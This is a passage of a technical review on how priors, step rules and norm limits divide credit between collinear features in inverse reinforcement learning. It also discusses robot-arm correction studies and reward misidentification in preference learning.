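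Simulations show similar problems when features are correlated but not identical. *Conjugate priors for Bayesian Variable Selection in exponential family Generalized Linear Models* (2026) generates data in which one covariate is informative and the other is redundant. As their correlation grows, the inclusion probabilities separate the two less clearly, and selection accuracy falls. *Bayesian Variable Selection in Multivariate Regression Under Collinearity in the Design Matrix* (2025) gives a more extreme example, with ten predictors and four response variables. Only two neighbouring predictors matter, and they have a correlation of 0.7 and effects of 1.25 and −1. With strongly correlated errors and a spike-and-slab prior, the posterior mean shrinks both effects to nearly zero, so a posterior mean near zero is weak evidence that a feature is irrelevant.

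### Planning with an uncertain reward

A robot that maximizes expected reward makes no use of the posterior's spread. The reward is linear in the weights, so its expected value is

E[θ·f(τ)] = E[θ]·f(τ).

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) points out that maximizing expected reward over the posterior is the same as planning with the posterior mean. Suppose the robot can pass a flower bed on a paved path or take a detour that lowers its reward by 1.5. The posterior mean of the flower-bed weight is −1 under both the Gaussian and Laplace priors, so the robot passes the flower bed. A cautious robot might instead judge each option by the 2.5th percentile of its reward. For the paved path, that percentile is −2.4 under the Gaussian prior and −2.9 under the Laplace prior with scale 1. Both are below the detour's −1.5, so the robot takes the detour.

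Hadfield-Menell and colleagues developed this kind of caution for rewards that a designer writes by hand. They treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and only in the environment for which the designer wrote it. In one version of their method, the robot works out the feature counts f̃ that the written reward would produce in the training environment. It then applies maximum-entropy IRL as if it had seen β demonstrations with those counts:

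P(θ | written reward) ∝ P(θ) exp(βθ·f̃) / Z(θ)^β.

A larger β represents more trust in the designer. Weights that produce the same behaviour in the training environment have the same likelihood, as they do for real demonstrations.

One of their experiments uses collinear features. A robot has two sensors, and each reports whether a cell is grass, dirt or a target. The sensors always agree in training, so the behaviour there determines only the combined weight of each matching pair. The test environment also contains lava, which one sensor reads as grass and the other as a target. A robot that follows the written reward literally may head for the lava if that reward relies on the sensor that reads lava as a target. A more cautious robot samples weights from the posterior and plans for the worst of them. Some samples put the weight on the other sensor, so this robot prefers cells that both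 sensors report as targets. In their tests, it entered the lava less often than the literal robot.

The worst case depends partly on the number of samples. For the flower-bed weight under the Gaussian prior, the lowest of 10 samples is typically about −2.1, and the lowest of 1,000 is about −3.3.

It also matters whether the planner picks one worst weight vector for the whole route or a new one at each step. Consider a route that first crosses grass without flowers and then passes flowers without grass. If the two weights sum to −2, the whole route earns −2 however that total is split between them. A planner that uses −2.4 as the low value at each step would score the route at −4.8, even though the two weights cannot both be that low. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues nevertheless found the step-by-step version substantially more robust. They suspect this is because a small sample needs only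 one bad weight vector for each type of cell, not one that is bad for all types at once.

A cautious robot also needs a reference point for measuring reward. Suppose a designer replaces "near flower bed" with "away from flower bed", which is 1 wherever the old feature was 0. The posterior for the difference between the two paths is unchanged, but the robot's choice reverses. Under the old coding, the path beside the flower bed has a low value of −2.4 and the other path has 0, so the robot avoids the flowers. Under the new coding, the path beside the flower bed has 0 and the other has a low value of −0.4, so the robot takes the path beside the flowers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recommend measuring rewards relative to something meaningful, and in their comparison the average feature counts from training worked best. They also acknowledge that a cautious robot avoids unfamiliar good things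 as well as bad ones, and suggest using the posterior to decide what to ask the designer.

In *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration*, Ellis, Wigness and colleagues (2021) build caution into a single set of weights, so the robot does not have to plan with many rewards at once. They calculate the posterior over a grid of weight vectors and set each weight using its marginal distribution. If that distribution's entropy, a measure of uncertainty, is above a threshold, they use the lowest allowed value. Otherwise, they use the mean. In simulation, their robot completely avoided dangerous terrain in two of three test scenarios.

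This works when the uncertainty concerns one feature by itself, such as a terrain that never appeared in training. For collinear features, it counts the same uncertainty twice. If the robot's allowed weights were −2, −1 and 0, and both grass and flower beds exceeded the threshold, each would get −2, for a combined weight of −4. The predicted share of shortcuts would then fall from 12% to 2%, although the trips had determined that share quite well.

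### Sampling and the Laplace approximation

*Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that the posterior rarely has a closed form in IRL. Many methods therefore use Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) to sample weights, drawing more often from regions of higher posterior probability. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), for example, samples this way under a uniform prior and can compute either a MAP or a mean reward from the samples.

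Collinear features slow this wandering. The robot's posterior is a long, narrow ridge, and a Gibbs sampler, which redraws one weight at a time while holding the others fixed, can move only a short distance along it in each round. If the correlation between the two weights is ρ, the sampler needs about (1 + ρ²)/(1 − ρ²) rounds to produce the equivalent of one independent sample, which is about 12 rounds after 100 trips and about 1,050 after 10,000. *Scalable Bayesian shrinkage and uncertainty quantification in high-dimensional regression* (2017) also warns that a standard Gibbs sampler for the Bayesian lasso can perform poorly when predictors are highly correlated. Sampling the sum and difference of the robot's two weights instead avoids the problem, because they are independent under the Gaussian prior.

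If a sampler has barely moved along the ridge, its error bars are too narrow and its split of credit depends on where it started. Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, use a Gaussian prior with standard deviation 1 on each of 16 weights. Their method sorts demonstrations by expert and learns a reward for each group. In each of 500 rounds, it proposes a random change with standard deviation 0.01 to every weight in a group. Even if it accepted every proposal, a weight would typically move only 0.01 × √500 = 0.22 along a flat direction, about a fifth of the prior's standard deviation. The method still sorted the demonstrations of two experts perfectly, which was their main aim, but that much movement would be too little to measure the uncertainty in the split between collinear features.

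The Laplace approximation avoids sampling by replacing the posterior with a Gaussian centred on the MAP estimate. The Gaussian's covariance is the inverse of the negative second derivative of the log posterior. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) applies this approximation to linear rewards with a Gaussian prior, though the theorem in its main text omits the minus sign and the inverse, which an implementation needs. For the robot with a Gaussian prior, the approximation gives the correct standard deviation of 0.71 for t, because the posterior along the flat direction is exactly Gaussian. With a Laplace prior it fails, because the log posterior has no curvature between the corners, which would imply an infinite variance, and no second derivative at the corners.

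Vuorio and colleagues justify the Gaussian approximation with the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, which states that under certain conditions the posterior approaches a Gaussian as data accumulate. Those conditions fail along a flat direction, where more demonstrations add no information, so the approximation is only as good there as a Gaussian approximation of the prior. Their method explicitly handles one such gap, the cost of exploring. It is designed for experts who know something the robot does not and therefore never demonstrate how to find it out. Because the cost of exploring can't be inferred from the demonstrations, the designer supplies a separate prior for it.

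## Norm limits, starting points and step rules that act as priors

A fitting program with no penalty and no stated prior still starts from some pair of weights, updates them by some rule and may limit them to some range. When features are collinear, these choices act as a prior.

### Additive steps keep the starting difference

Plain gradient ascent repeatedly adds a small multiple η of the gradient to the weights:

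θ ← θ + η(observed counts − expected counts).

Features that are exact copies have identical gradients, so the difference between their weights stays at its starting value. For the robot, weights that start at (0, 0) end at the even split, (−1, −1). Weights that start at 0.9 for grass and 0.1 for the flower bed end at −0.60 and −1.40.

More generally, let a list how much the shortcut adds to each count, let s be the reward difference that the trips support, and let θ₀ be the starting weights. Every step is a multiple of a, so the fit ends at

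θ̂ = θ₀ + a(s − a·θ₀)/(a·a).

This is the earlier rule for a Gaussian prior with equal variances and the starting point as its mean. Starting at zero therefore divides credit as an L2 penalty does, even when the features have different units. If the flower-bed count is ten times the grass count, the weights are again about −0.02 for grass and −0.20 for flower beds.

Many programs start from random weights instead. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Alger, 2017), a collection of open-source code, draws each starting weight uniformly between 0 and 1 and then takes plain additive steps with no penalty. On the robot's trips, each final weight would fall between −1.5 and −0.5, depending on the draw, and more trips would not narrow this range. Lu (2017) says the maximum-entropy code in *Implementations of inverse reinforcement learning algorithms in Python/Tensorflow* was largely influenced by Alger's.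 Lecture slides by Poupart (2021) also start from random weights.

Alger's grid example contains an exact flat direction. Each of the 25 cells has its own feature, and every demonstration lasts 15 steps, so the feature counts always add up to 15. The 25 components of the gradient therefore sum to zero, and the average weight stays at its random starting value of about 0.5. The true reward is 1 in one corner and 0 elsewhere, an average of 0.04. The offset does not affect behaviour, because every trajectory has the same length, but a reader who took the weights literally would conclude that the demonstrator found almost every cell rewarding.

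The starting point also affects features that are only nearly collinear, because programs stop after a limited number of steps. In a direction where the average log-likelihood has curvature h, t steps with step size η cover a fraction 1 − (1 − ηh)ᵗ of the distance to the best fit. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.99, h is 0.199 along the sum of the weights and 0.001 along their difference. With η = 0.01, about 1,500 steps cover 95% of the distance along the sum but only 1.5% along the difference, where reaching 95% takes about 300,000 steps. A plot of the log-likelihood would look flat long before then, so the designer would probably have stopped.

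Setting a penalty does not always remove the influence of the starting weights. Alger's neural-network version accepts L1 and L2 coefficients for its hidden layers, but the code subtracts the penalty's value, rather than the penalty's derivative, from the gradient. This lowers the gradient of every weight in a layer by the same amount, which pushes negative weights further from zero.

### Multiplicative steps keep the starting ratio

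Kivinen and Warmuth (1997), in *Exponentiated Gradient versus Gradient Descent for Linear Predictors*, derive a different step rule from the same principle as the additive one. Each update approximately minimizes the distance from the old weights plus η times the loss on the latest example. If the distance is half the squared Euclidean distance, the result is gradient descent. If it is the relative entropy between the new and old weights, the result is the exponentiated gradient, which multiplies each weight by a factor:

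θⱼ ← θⱼ · exp(−η × slope of the loss in θⱼ).

Their basic version then rescales the weights to sum to 1. Without that rescaling, the rule can fit costs, which are reward weights with the sign reversed. Positive costs stay positive, and costs that start at zero stay at zero.

Exact copies have the same slope, so each step multiplies both costs by the same factor and preserves their ratio. The table shows the robot's two final costs, which must total 1.99.

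| Starting costs (grass, flower bed) | After additive steps | After multiplicative steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 1.40, 0.60 | 1.79, 0.20 |
| 0.09, 0.01 | 1.04, 0.96 | 1.79, 0.20 |

Making the starting values small nearly eliminates the effect of a random start when steps are additive, but not when they are multiplicative, because then only the ratio of the starting values matters. If both starting costs are uniform between 0 and 1, half the time one feature ends up with at least twice the other's cost, and one time in nine it ends up with at least 90% of the total.

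Differences in units have a larger effect under multiplicative steps. If the flower-bed count is twice the grass count, its gradient is twice as large, so each step multiplies the flower-bed weight by the square of the factor used for the grass weight. The next table includes Adam, an optimizer that divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient. This cancels the difference in gradients, so both weights move by the same amount.

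| Step rule | Starting costs | Grass cost | Flower-bed cost | Flower bed's share of the contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 0.01, 0.01 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 67% |
| Additive | 0.01, 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 80% |
| Multiplicative | 0.01, 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 95% |
| Multiplicative | 1, 1 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 61% |

Multiplicative steps from a small start come close to the L1 solution, which assigns all the cost to the feature with the larger count. Among all costs that fit the trips, these steps select the ones with the smallest relative entropy to the start, which is the sum of θⱼ log(θⱼ/θ₀ⱼ) − θⱼ over the features, plus a constant. When the start is tiny, the logarithm is large and almost the same for every feature with a non-negligible cost, so the sum is roughly proportional to the total cost. The effect depends on the start. In the last row, the costs have to shrink from their starting values,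 and the cost of the feature with the larger count shrinks faster.

Kivinen and Warmuth also give a version of the multiplicative method that allows negative as well as positive weights and caps their total absolute value. For 1,000 features with values between −1 and 1, of which three matter equally, the bounds on worst-case squared error are about 137 for this method and 3,000 for gradient descent. Gradient descent has the better bound when every feature matters and each example contains only one of them. These proofs cover only squared error, so they suggest but do not establish how the methods behave in IRL.

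### Step rules in the taxi study and in current software

In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, a companion paper to the taxi study, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) describe a version of that study's exponentiated gradient method. It starts from random costs, picks one trip at a time and multiplies each cost by an exponential factor, with step sizes that shrink as 1/t. They write that this raises the cost of features the model over-predicts, but for positive costs the printed formula lowers it, so an implementation has to reverse the sign of the gradient.

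The companion paper supports the earlier suspicion that the road features are collinear. In its example of a driver's feature counts, the miles by road type, by speed and by number of lanes each add up to 5.6. When these totals agree on every route, multiplicative steps without a penalty leave the ratio of the product of the road-type costs to the product of the speed costs at its starting value. The random start therefore determines how a mile's cost is split between road type and speed.

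The original paper by Ziebart and colleagues reports a learned cost of 1.4 seconds per road segment, in addition to the costs of turns, and this figure has a similar problem. They classify every transition between segments as straight, left, right, hard left or hard right, and a route has one more segment than it has transitions. Adding a second to the segment cost and subtracting a second from all five transition costs therefore raises the cost of every route by one second. The 1.4 seconds has no meaning on its own unless a convention sets the cost of going straight.

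The companion model does have an explicit penalty, Σλᵢθᵢ², because it adds copies of features that are active only at certain times. On a trip in the morning rush hour, for example, the general interstate count and the rush-hour interstate count are identical. With a penalty, the best weights are unique, so the starting weights should not matter in the end. But with step sizes proportional to 1/t, a million steps sum to only about 14 times the first, so a weak penalty may leave much of the random starting weights in place.

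More recent software mostly uses additive steps or Adam. The open-source library imitation uses Adam by default for maximum causal entropy IRL. In its tutorial *Learn a Reward Function using Maximum Conditional Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the weights of a linear reward have a norm of 0.883 at iteration 0, so the fit does not start from zero. The norm reaches 5.59 by iteration 750, which makes the effect of the starting weights on the result fairly small. When two features are exact copies, Adam preserves the initial difference between their weights, as plain additive steps do.

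### Weights with a fixed norm

Some methods fix the reward's arbitrary scale by limiting the size of the weights. The documentation of the software library mlpy describes one such method, by Abbeel and Ng. It looks for weights, with an L2 norm of at most 1, under which the demonstrator's average feature counts score higher than those of every other policy found so far by the largest possible margin. For the robot, the demonstrator averages 0.12 of each feature per trip, and a policy that always takes the shortcut averages 1. The margin is −0.88(θ_grass + θ_bed), so maximizing it makes the combined weight as negative as the limit allows.

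| Limit on the weights | Best weights (grass, flower bed) | Combined weight | Combined weight with k copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 norm at most 1 | −0.71, −0.71 only | −1.41 | −√k |
| L1 norm at most 1 | Any same-sign split of −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Each weight between −1 and 1 | −1, −1 only | −2 | −k |

The L2 limit is a circle, and the even split is the point on it with the largest combined weight. The L1 limit is a diamond, and the combined weight is constant along one of its sides, so every point on that side ties for the largest. Alger's linear program for large state spaces uses the limit in the last row, which also favours spreading the weight.

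Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a Bayesian analysis to bound how much worse a robot's policy might be than the best policy under the demonstrator's unknown reward. Multiplying the reward by a constant would multiply this difference too, so they fix the L1 norm of the weights at 1. They assume a uniform prior, restrict their sampler to weights with that norm and leave other priors to future work.

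Independent Laplace priors on the weights become a uniform prior on the diamond when we keep only the weights' direction and discard their size. Gaussian priors become a uniform prior on the circle in the same way. Fixing the size has a further effect when the likelihood also contains a reliability constant, as Brown and Niekum's does. The table applies their L1 norm and uniform prior to the robot's 100 trips.

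| Reliability constant | Shortcuts expected in 100 if both weights are negative | Best-fitting weights | Posterior probability that both are negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | Any same-sign split of −1 | 94% |
| 2 | 12 | Almost exactly any same-sign split of −1 | 84% |
| 3 | 5 | −0.83 and 0.17, in either order | 6% |

The demonstrator took 12 shortcuts. With a reliability constant of 3, two negative weights would predict only 5. Because the norm is fixed at 1, the model can predict more shortcuts only if one weight is positive and cancels part of the negative one. The posterior then implies that the demonstrator almost certainly likes either grass or flower beds, even though the designer changed only the assumed reliability. In a model with many features, other weights could account for some of the leftover norm, weakening the effect.

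A fixed L2 norm can also produce false precision. With a norm of 1, a reliability constant of 1 and a uniform prior on the circle, the posterior centres on the even split. The standard deviation of each weight is about 0.2 after 100 trips and 0.02 after 10,000. This precision comes from the norm limit, because the combined weight that best fits the trips is larger than the circle allows, and the even split comes closest to it. Methods that learn from people's choices between two trajectories often use the same logistic formula, and a fixed norm would affect them in the same way.

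Brown and Niekum also calculate a simple worst-case bound. Among rewards with an L1 norm of 1, a policy does worst compared with the demonstrator under the one that puts all its weight on the feature whose count differs most between them. They consider this bound too pessimistic, because such a reward may be very unlikely given the demonstrations. That objection does not apply along a flat direction. For example, a reward that puts all its weight on flower beds fits the original trips as well as any other same-sign split between grass and flower beds, and it can be the worst case when the robot moves to a place with flower beds but no grass.

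### Sign constraints

Designers often know the direction of an effect, and many programs let them require costs to be nonnegative. For the robot, this rules out (−5, 3) and every other pair with opposite signs but leaves the whole segment from (−2, 0) to (0, −2), so the flower-bed weight can be anything from −2 to 0. If the designer reports −1, the worst-case error is 1, compared with 4 when each weight could lie between −5 and 5. The predicted chance that the robot takes the path beside the flower bed still ranges from 12% to 50%.

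When two features are near copies, a sign constraint can set a weight to exactly zero without any L1 penalty. In the earlier example, where the correlation is 0.99 and the true weights are both −1, the constraint sets one of the two weights to zero about 65% of the time, almost as often as the L1 penalty does.

The constraint's effect also depends on how the designer codes the features. If "on pavement" replaces "near flower bed" and neither feature may have a positive weight, any negative weight on pavement would make the shortcut more attractive. The only best fit therefore puts the full −2 on grass and zero on pavement.

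The constraint hides evidence if the assumed sign is wrong. In the garden with the lawn route, the trips suggest a liking for flowers, but a fit that forbids a positive flower-bed weight sets that weight to zero and the grass weight to −2.69. That model predicts six lawn trips in 100. If it were correct, the chance of seeing none would be about 0.2%.

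## What robot-learning experiments show

The delivery robot faces a single choice between routes with exact copies of a feature, so the effect of a prior on its weights is easy to calculate. In most robotics experiments, people could separate the features with some effort, and the researchers mainly measure how well the robot behaves. The most detailed evidence on how an update rule divides credit comes from a study in which people corrected a robot arm by pushing it.

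### Pushing a robot arm

Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, had a robot arm carry a cup to a table using a linear reward in which some weights were wrong. When a person pushed the arm, the robot treated the push as evidence about the weights, updated them and replanned its path. The reward had three features: the length of the path, the cup's distance from the table and the cup's angle. Someone who pushes the arm down to lower the cup can easily tilt it too, so distance and angle often change together by accident.

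For each push, the method bends the planned path smoothly in the direction of the push and treats the result as the path the person wants. Let ΔΦ be the feature counts of the bent path minus those of the planned path. Losey and colleagues use a maximum-entropy model in which the bent path becomes more likely as its reward rises and less likely as it moves away from the planned path. They approximate the normalizing term by expanding it around the planned path, which leaves a log-likelihood of θ·ΔΦ plus terms that do not depend on the weights. They then add a Gaussian prior with variance α, centred on the robot's initial weights θ⁰ and not on zero. The MAP estimate maximizes

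θ·ΣΔΦ − |θ − θ⁰|²/(2α),

where the first sum runs over all pushes so far. Setting the slope to zero gives the all-at-once rule:

θ̂ = θ⁰ + αΣΔΦ.

Each push therefore changes every weight by α times the change in its feature. Exact copies would receive equal changes, as they do under any Gaussian prior with equal, independent variances. The prior matters more here than in ordinary maximum-entropy IRL because the approximate log-likelihood is linear in the weights. Without the prior, even the copies' combined weight would grow without limit. In practice, the person also limits the weights by not pushing once the robot moves as desired.

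The second rule, one-at-a-time, assumes that each push has a single purpose. The robot picks the feature that changed most and updates only its weight, again by α times the change. Ideally, it would find the weight whose change best explains the push, but that calculation is too slow during a movement. Losey and colleagues normalize the features first so that their changes are comparable.

The two rules differ in much the same way as L1 and L2 penalties, although neither contains an L1 penalty. For a fixed sum of absolute weight changes, θ·ΔΦ increases most when only the weight of the feature that moved most is changed. For a fixed sum of squared weight changes, it increases most when the changes are proportional to ΔΦ, as in the all-at-once rule. The one-at-a-time rule is sparse only within each push, so every weight may have changed after several pushes.

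For example, suppose α is 1 and a person wants only to lower the cup. The first push changes the table feature by 0.30 and the cup feature by 0.10. The second push is clumsier and changes them by 0.15 and 0.20.

| Rule | Weight changes after the first push (table, cup) | Weight changes after both pushes (table, cup) |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 0.30, 0.10 | 0.45, 0.30 |
| One at a time | 0.30, 0 | 0.30, 0.20 |

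After the first push, the one-at-a-time rule has learned exactly what the person intended. On the second push, it picks the wrong feature and discards the useful part of the correction. It still ends with a smaller unwanted change to the cup weight, but also a smaller intended change to the table weight.

Losey and colleagues first compared the rules in simulation, using distance from the person's body instead of the cup's angle. When the simulated person pushed exactly as intended, both rules learned the correct weights. They then simulated a person who tended to pull the cup toward their own body while lowering it. This person had to correct the all-at-once robot at 5.24 time steps on average, compared with 3.56 for the one-at-a-time robot. The all-at-once robot at first learned a false preference about distance from the person that later pushes had to undo.

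### The user study

Twelve people then tried both rules on a real robot arm with seven joints. The robot started the first task with only the table weight wrong, and the second with both the table and cup weights wrong. The researchers could not observe participants' preferences, so they chose the "true" weights and showed each participant the path those weights produce. They explained how each rule worked but did not tell participants how to push.

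The main measure was the dot product of the final learned weights and the true weights, which is higher when they are better aligned. The one-at-a-time rule did better overall (F(1,81) = 29.86, p < 0.0001). The F-statistic compares the difference between conditions with the unexplained variation, and chance alone would give values near 1. The advantage depended on the task (interaction F(1,81) = 13.07, p < 0.01).

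| Result at the end of learning | Task 1: only the table weight wrong | Task 2: both weights wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the true weights | No significant difference | One at a time better |
| Error in the cup's angle | One at a time better | One at a time better |
| Error in the distance from the table | One at a time worse | One at a time better |

In the first task, the one-at-a-time rule helped protect the already correct cup weight, but it left the cup's distance from the table further from the ideal than the all-at-once rule did (p < 0.001). Losey and colleagues conclude that it is not yet clear which rule is better for such simple corrections. The larger table error may have occurred because, as with the second push in the example, a push that tilts the cup more than it lowers it teaches the one-at-a-time robot nothing about the table.

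The one-at-a-time robot also changed its weights in the wrong direction less often in both tasks, and participants reported less need to undo its mistakes. But how long and how hard people pushed did not differ significantly between the two rules, and the paths the arm followed showed no overall difference in true reward.

The F-statistics make the evidence look larger than it is because the 81 in parentheses reflects repeated runs by the same 12 people, 11 of whom had technical backgrounds. The dot product also misses some errors. If the true weights were 1 for the table and 0 for the cup, learned weights of (1, 0) and (1, 5) would both score 1. The separate results for the table and cup are more informative for interpreting single weights.

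Accidental co-movement is related to collinearity, but a careful push can separate the two features because the cup can come down without tilting. If the robot learns a wrong cup weight, the person sees the cup tilt on the new path and can correct it. With exact copies, every push changes both features, and every split with the same combined weight produces the same path, so the person would see nothing to correct. The one-at-a-time rule would also be harder to defend for near copies, because if two features changed by 0.30 and 0.29 on every push, the first would always receive all the credit.

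### Penalizing each change of the weights

Mehrdad and colleagues also restrict how the weights change by applying their elastic net to each update. In their first experiments, a simulated point has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. Two of the cost features oppose each other. One grows with the squared distance from the goal, and the other grows with the square of the point's position and velocity, which pulls the point back toward the start.

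On a line with the start at 0 and the goal at 1, the part of the cost that depends on position x would be

ax² + b(x − 1)²,

which is lowest at x = b/(a + b). With equal weights, the point would settle halfway. Dividing weight wrongly between these two features therefore changes the behaviour immediately, unlike in the delivery robot's garden, where every split predicts the same trips.

An earlier method, PI²-IRL, handled this division poorly. It learns from noisy variations of the demonstration, and it did not lower the weight on the second feature enough at the end of the path, so the point drifted back toward the start. It missed the goal in two of three scenes. The new method reached the goal in all three, and its paths were 1%, 19% and 13% worse than the best ones under the true weights.

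In the scene with four obstacles, Mehrdad and colleagues then removed three parts of their method: the elastic net, a set of shortened paths that begin partway along the recorded ones, and a check that accepts a weight change only if it brings the resulting path closer to the demonstration.

| Parts in use | Result |
|---|---|
| None of the three | Fails completely |
| Shortened paths | Some paths reach the goal |
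| Shortened paths and the check | All paths reach the goal, but several hit obstacles |
| Shortened paths and the elastic net | Similar improvement, with similar collisions |
| All three | Best result |

The elastic net clearly helped, but its L1 and L2 terms were only tested together. Most of the benefit probably came from the L2 term, since its strength was 10⁻² and the L1 term's was only 10⁻⁶. The results describe paths, not weights, so they do not show whether the penalty divided credit more accurately.

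In a second experiment, which used a simulated seven-joint Kuka arm and 37 cost features, Mehrdad and colleagues replaced the elastic net with a limit of 0 to 1 on each weight. On the original task, the learned path's cost under the true weights was 14% above the best possible. When they moved the obstacles and the goal, its cost was twice that of the path planned with the true weights. The learned weights thus nearly reproduced the desired behaviour in the original scene but implied quite different trade-offs in the new one.

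The learned path was arguably better in one respect, because it avoided obstacles that the path planned with the true weights hit. Mehrdad and colleagues suspect that small weight changes produce better-balanced weights, but say this needs further study. Since the elastic net was off in this experiment, any better balance must have come from other parts of the method, such as the equal starting weights, the limits or the check on each step.

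### Selecting features with a penalty or a score

In *Learning Objective Functions for Manipulation*, Kalakrishnan, Pastor and colleagues (2013) put an L1 penalty on the weights themselves rather than on changes. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' page *inverse optimal control* says they wanted designers to be able to specify a wide range of candidate features and leave the selection to the penalty. They learned one cost function for choosing among the many arm positions that put the hand in the same place, and another for whole paths in grasping and manipulation. Their method outperformed earlier ones on high-dimensional problems.

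This result suggests that L1 selection can find a set of features sufficient for good movement, though the demonstrator may still have cared about the discarded features.

Another way to shorten the list of features is to score each one before fitting any weights. In *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki (2024) start with the state variables and their squares and products. They estimate each recorded trajectory's probability, then calculate an F-statistic for how well each feature's total over the trajectory predicts the log of that probability. The highest-scoring features go into a maximum-entropy fit, which starts from random weights between −1 and 1 and has no stated penalty.

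Feature selection made a large difference in one of the three tasks, balancing a pole on a cart. The average score out of 500 was 455 with the selected features, 115 with all the candidate features, and 93 with features picked by hand. In the other two tasks, the selected features and the full set gave almost the same result.

Scoring features one by one does nothing to remove duplicates. Exact copies have the same score, so the method keeps both or drops both unless the cutoff falls between them. The same is true of a feature and its negative, because the F-statistic depends on the strength of a correlation, not its sign.

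The pendulum task probably contains a pair of collinear features. Its standard state variables are the pendulum's angular velocity and the cosine and sine of its angle, so the candidate features include the squared cosine and the squared sine, which always add to 1. If every run has the same length, the totals of these two features move in exactly opposite directions and get the same score.

If the selection keeps both features, the demonstrations determine only the difference between their weights. The sum stays at its random starting value, anywhere between −2 and 2. For a fitted difference of 1, the weights can range from (−0.5, −1.5) to (1.5, 0.5). These pairs produce the same behaviour, although the first looks like two penalties and the second like two rewards.

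A follow-up paper, *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues, 2024), applies a similar method to simulated walking and running robots. It acknowledges that scoring features separately "does not account for interactions between features" and leaves these interactions to the later IRL fit. That fit can account for them only if behaviour distinguishes the features.

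The follow-up describes its rewards, which have 10 to 20 parameters, as transparent and easy to edit. For a two-legged running robot called HalfCheetah, the researchers interpreted one variable, s₈, as forward speed. Doubling its coefficient raised the robot's average speed from 0.12 to 0.17, and halving it lowered the speed to 0.09. These changes in speed are better evidence about the coefficient than its size alone, though speeds varied widely within each condition (standard deviations of 0.08 to 0.18).

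Another of their interpretations is less convincing. They associate negative coefficients on two other variables, including s₁₆, with the true reward's penalty on large joint forces. But s₁₆ appears in the learned reward only as −0.06 × s₁₆ × s₈. When s₈ is positive, this term penalizes positive values of s₁₆ and rewards negative ones, whereas a penalty on large forces would apply in both directions.

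### Rewards that rely on correlated features

The experiments so far mostly start from demonstrations or corrections. Researchers have studied misleading correlations more directly in rewards learned from preferences, where a person compares two trajectories. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks on up to 52,326 such comparisons. They generated the preferences from a known reward so they could check what each network had learned.

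In the Reacher task, a simulated two-joint arm has to touch a target. In the other tasks, a robot feeds a person with a spoon or scratches an itch on the person's arm. The table gives the test accuracy of the reward learned from the largest data set, followed by success rates for robots trained on the learned rewards and on the true reward.

| Task | Test accuracy, 52,326 comparisons | Success, 780 comparisons | Success, 7,140 comparisons | Success, 52,326 comparisons | Success with the true reward |
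|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 97% | 4% | 5% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 98% | 6% | 44% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching | 93% | 0% | 0.3% | 1% | 97% |

In every task, the reward learned from the largest data set was higher for the failing robot than for the successful one. The failures therefore came from the reward, not from the search for behaviour that maximizes it.

The feeding robot shows how a reward can be accurate on test data and still be wrong. Most training trajectories approach the mouth from the front, where the signed difference between the spoon and mouth positions is nearly interchangeable with the distance between them. The network learned to reward the signed difference, so the robot could earn more reward by moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. If 2% of trajectories went behind the head, about 96% of random pairs would include none of them,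 and a test on those pairs could not distinguish a reward based on signed difference from one based on distance.

In Reacher, joint speed was slightly correlated with reward in the training data. The network learned a small positive effect of speed, and the robot responded by spinning far faster than in any training example. At those speeds, the total contribution to the learned reward was large, even though the weight on speed was small. A designer who looked only for large weights could have missed this effect.

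Removing features that the true reward doesn't use, such as joint speed, greatly improved results on Reacher. This didn't help with feeding, because the misleading signed difference was an input to the true reward. A designer therefore can't always solve the problem by removing irrelevant features.

The same problem appears in smaller grid worlds. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six tasks with misleading correlations. In three, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves. In recordings where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops, still water predicts success, although the water would settle wherever the agent stopped. In the other three, the goal's position or colour is the misleading cue in 90% of training cases.

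In one experiment, 6 of 25 runs of the standard method failed, while the others learned a usable reward. Chen and colleagues' method maintains uncertainty about the network's weights, selects the comparisons expected to reduce that uncertainty most, and arranges the trajectories in a ranked chain so that each answer implies several others. It failed in 2 of 25 runs. The difference is encouraging but not conclusive (p = 0.08). On the hardest task, where the goal is one of four doors, all the methods they tested performed poorly.

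### Whether more data or regularization helped

More data helped when it included enough cases that separated the features. In Tien and colleagues' experiments, performance on the feeding task improved substantially with more data, but even with the largest data set it stayed far below performance with the true reward. In Reacher, moving from 780 to 52,326 comparisons raised test accuracy but lowered the average true return from −13 to −43. More data also helped in the two-legged running task, where the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed. The reward learned from the largest data set correctly scored expert behaviour above the behaviour of the robot trained on that reward, but the reward learned from 780 comparisons did not.

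Chen and colleagues found that the standard method still sometimes failed with 900 comparisons and needed 1,500 to match the consistency of their own method. They describe these amounts as 6 and 10 times their method's data, counting only the 150 comparisons it starts with. Their method also uses 150 answers for ranking, so the standard method needed about five times as many human answers in total. The choice of comparisons evidently mattered as well as their number.

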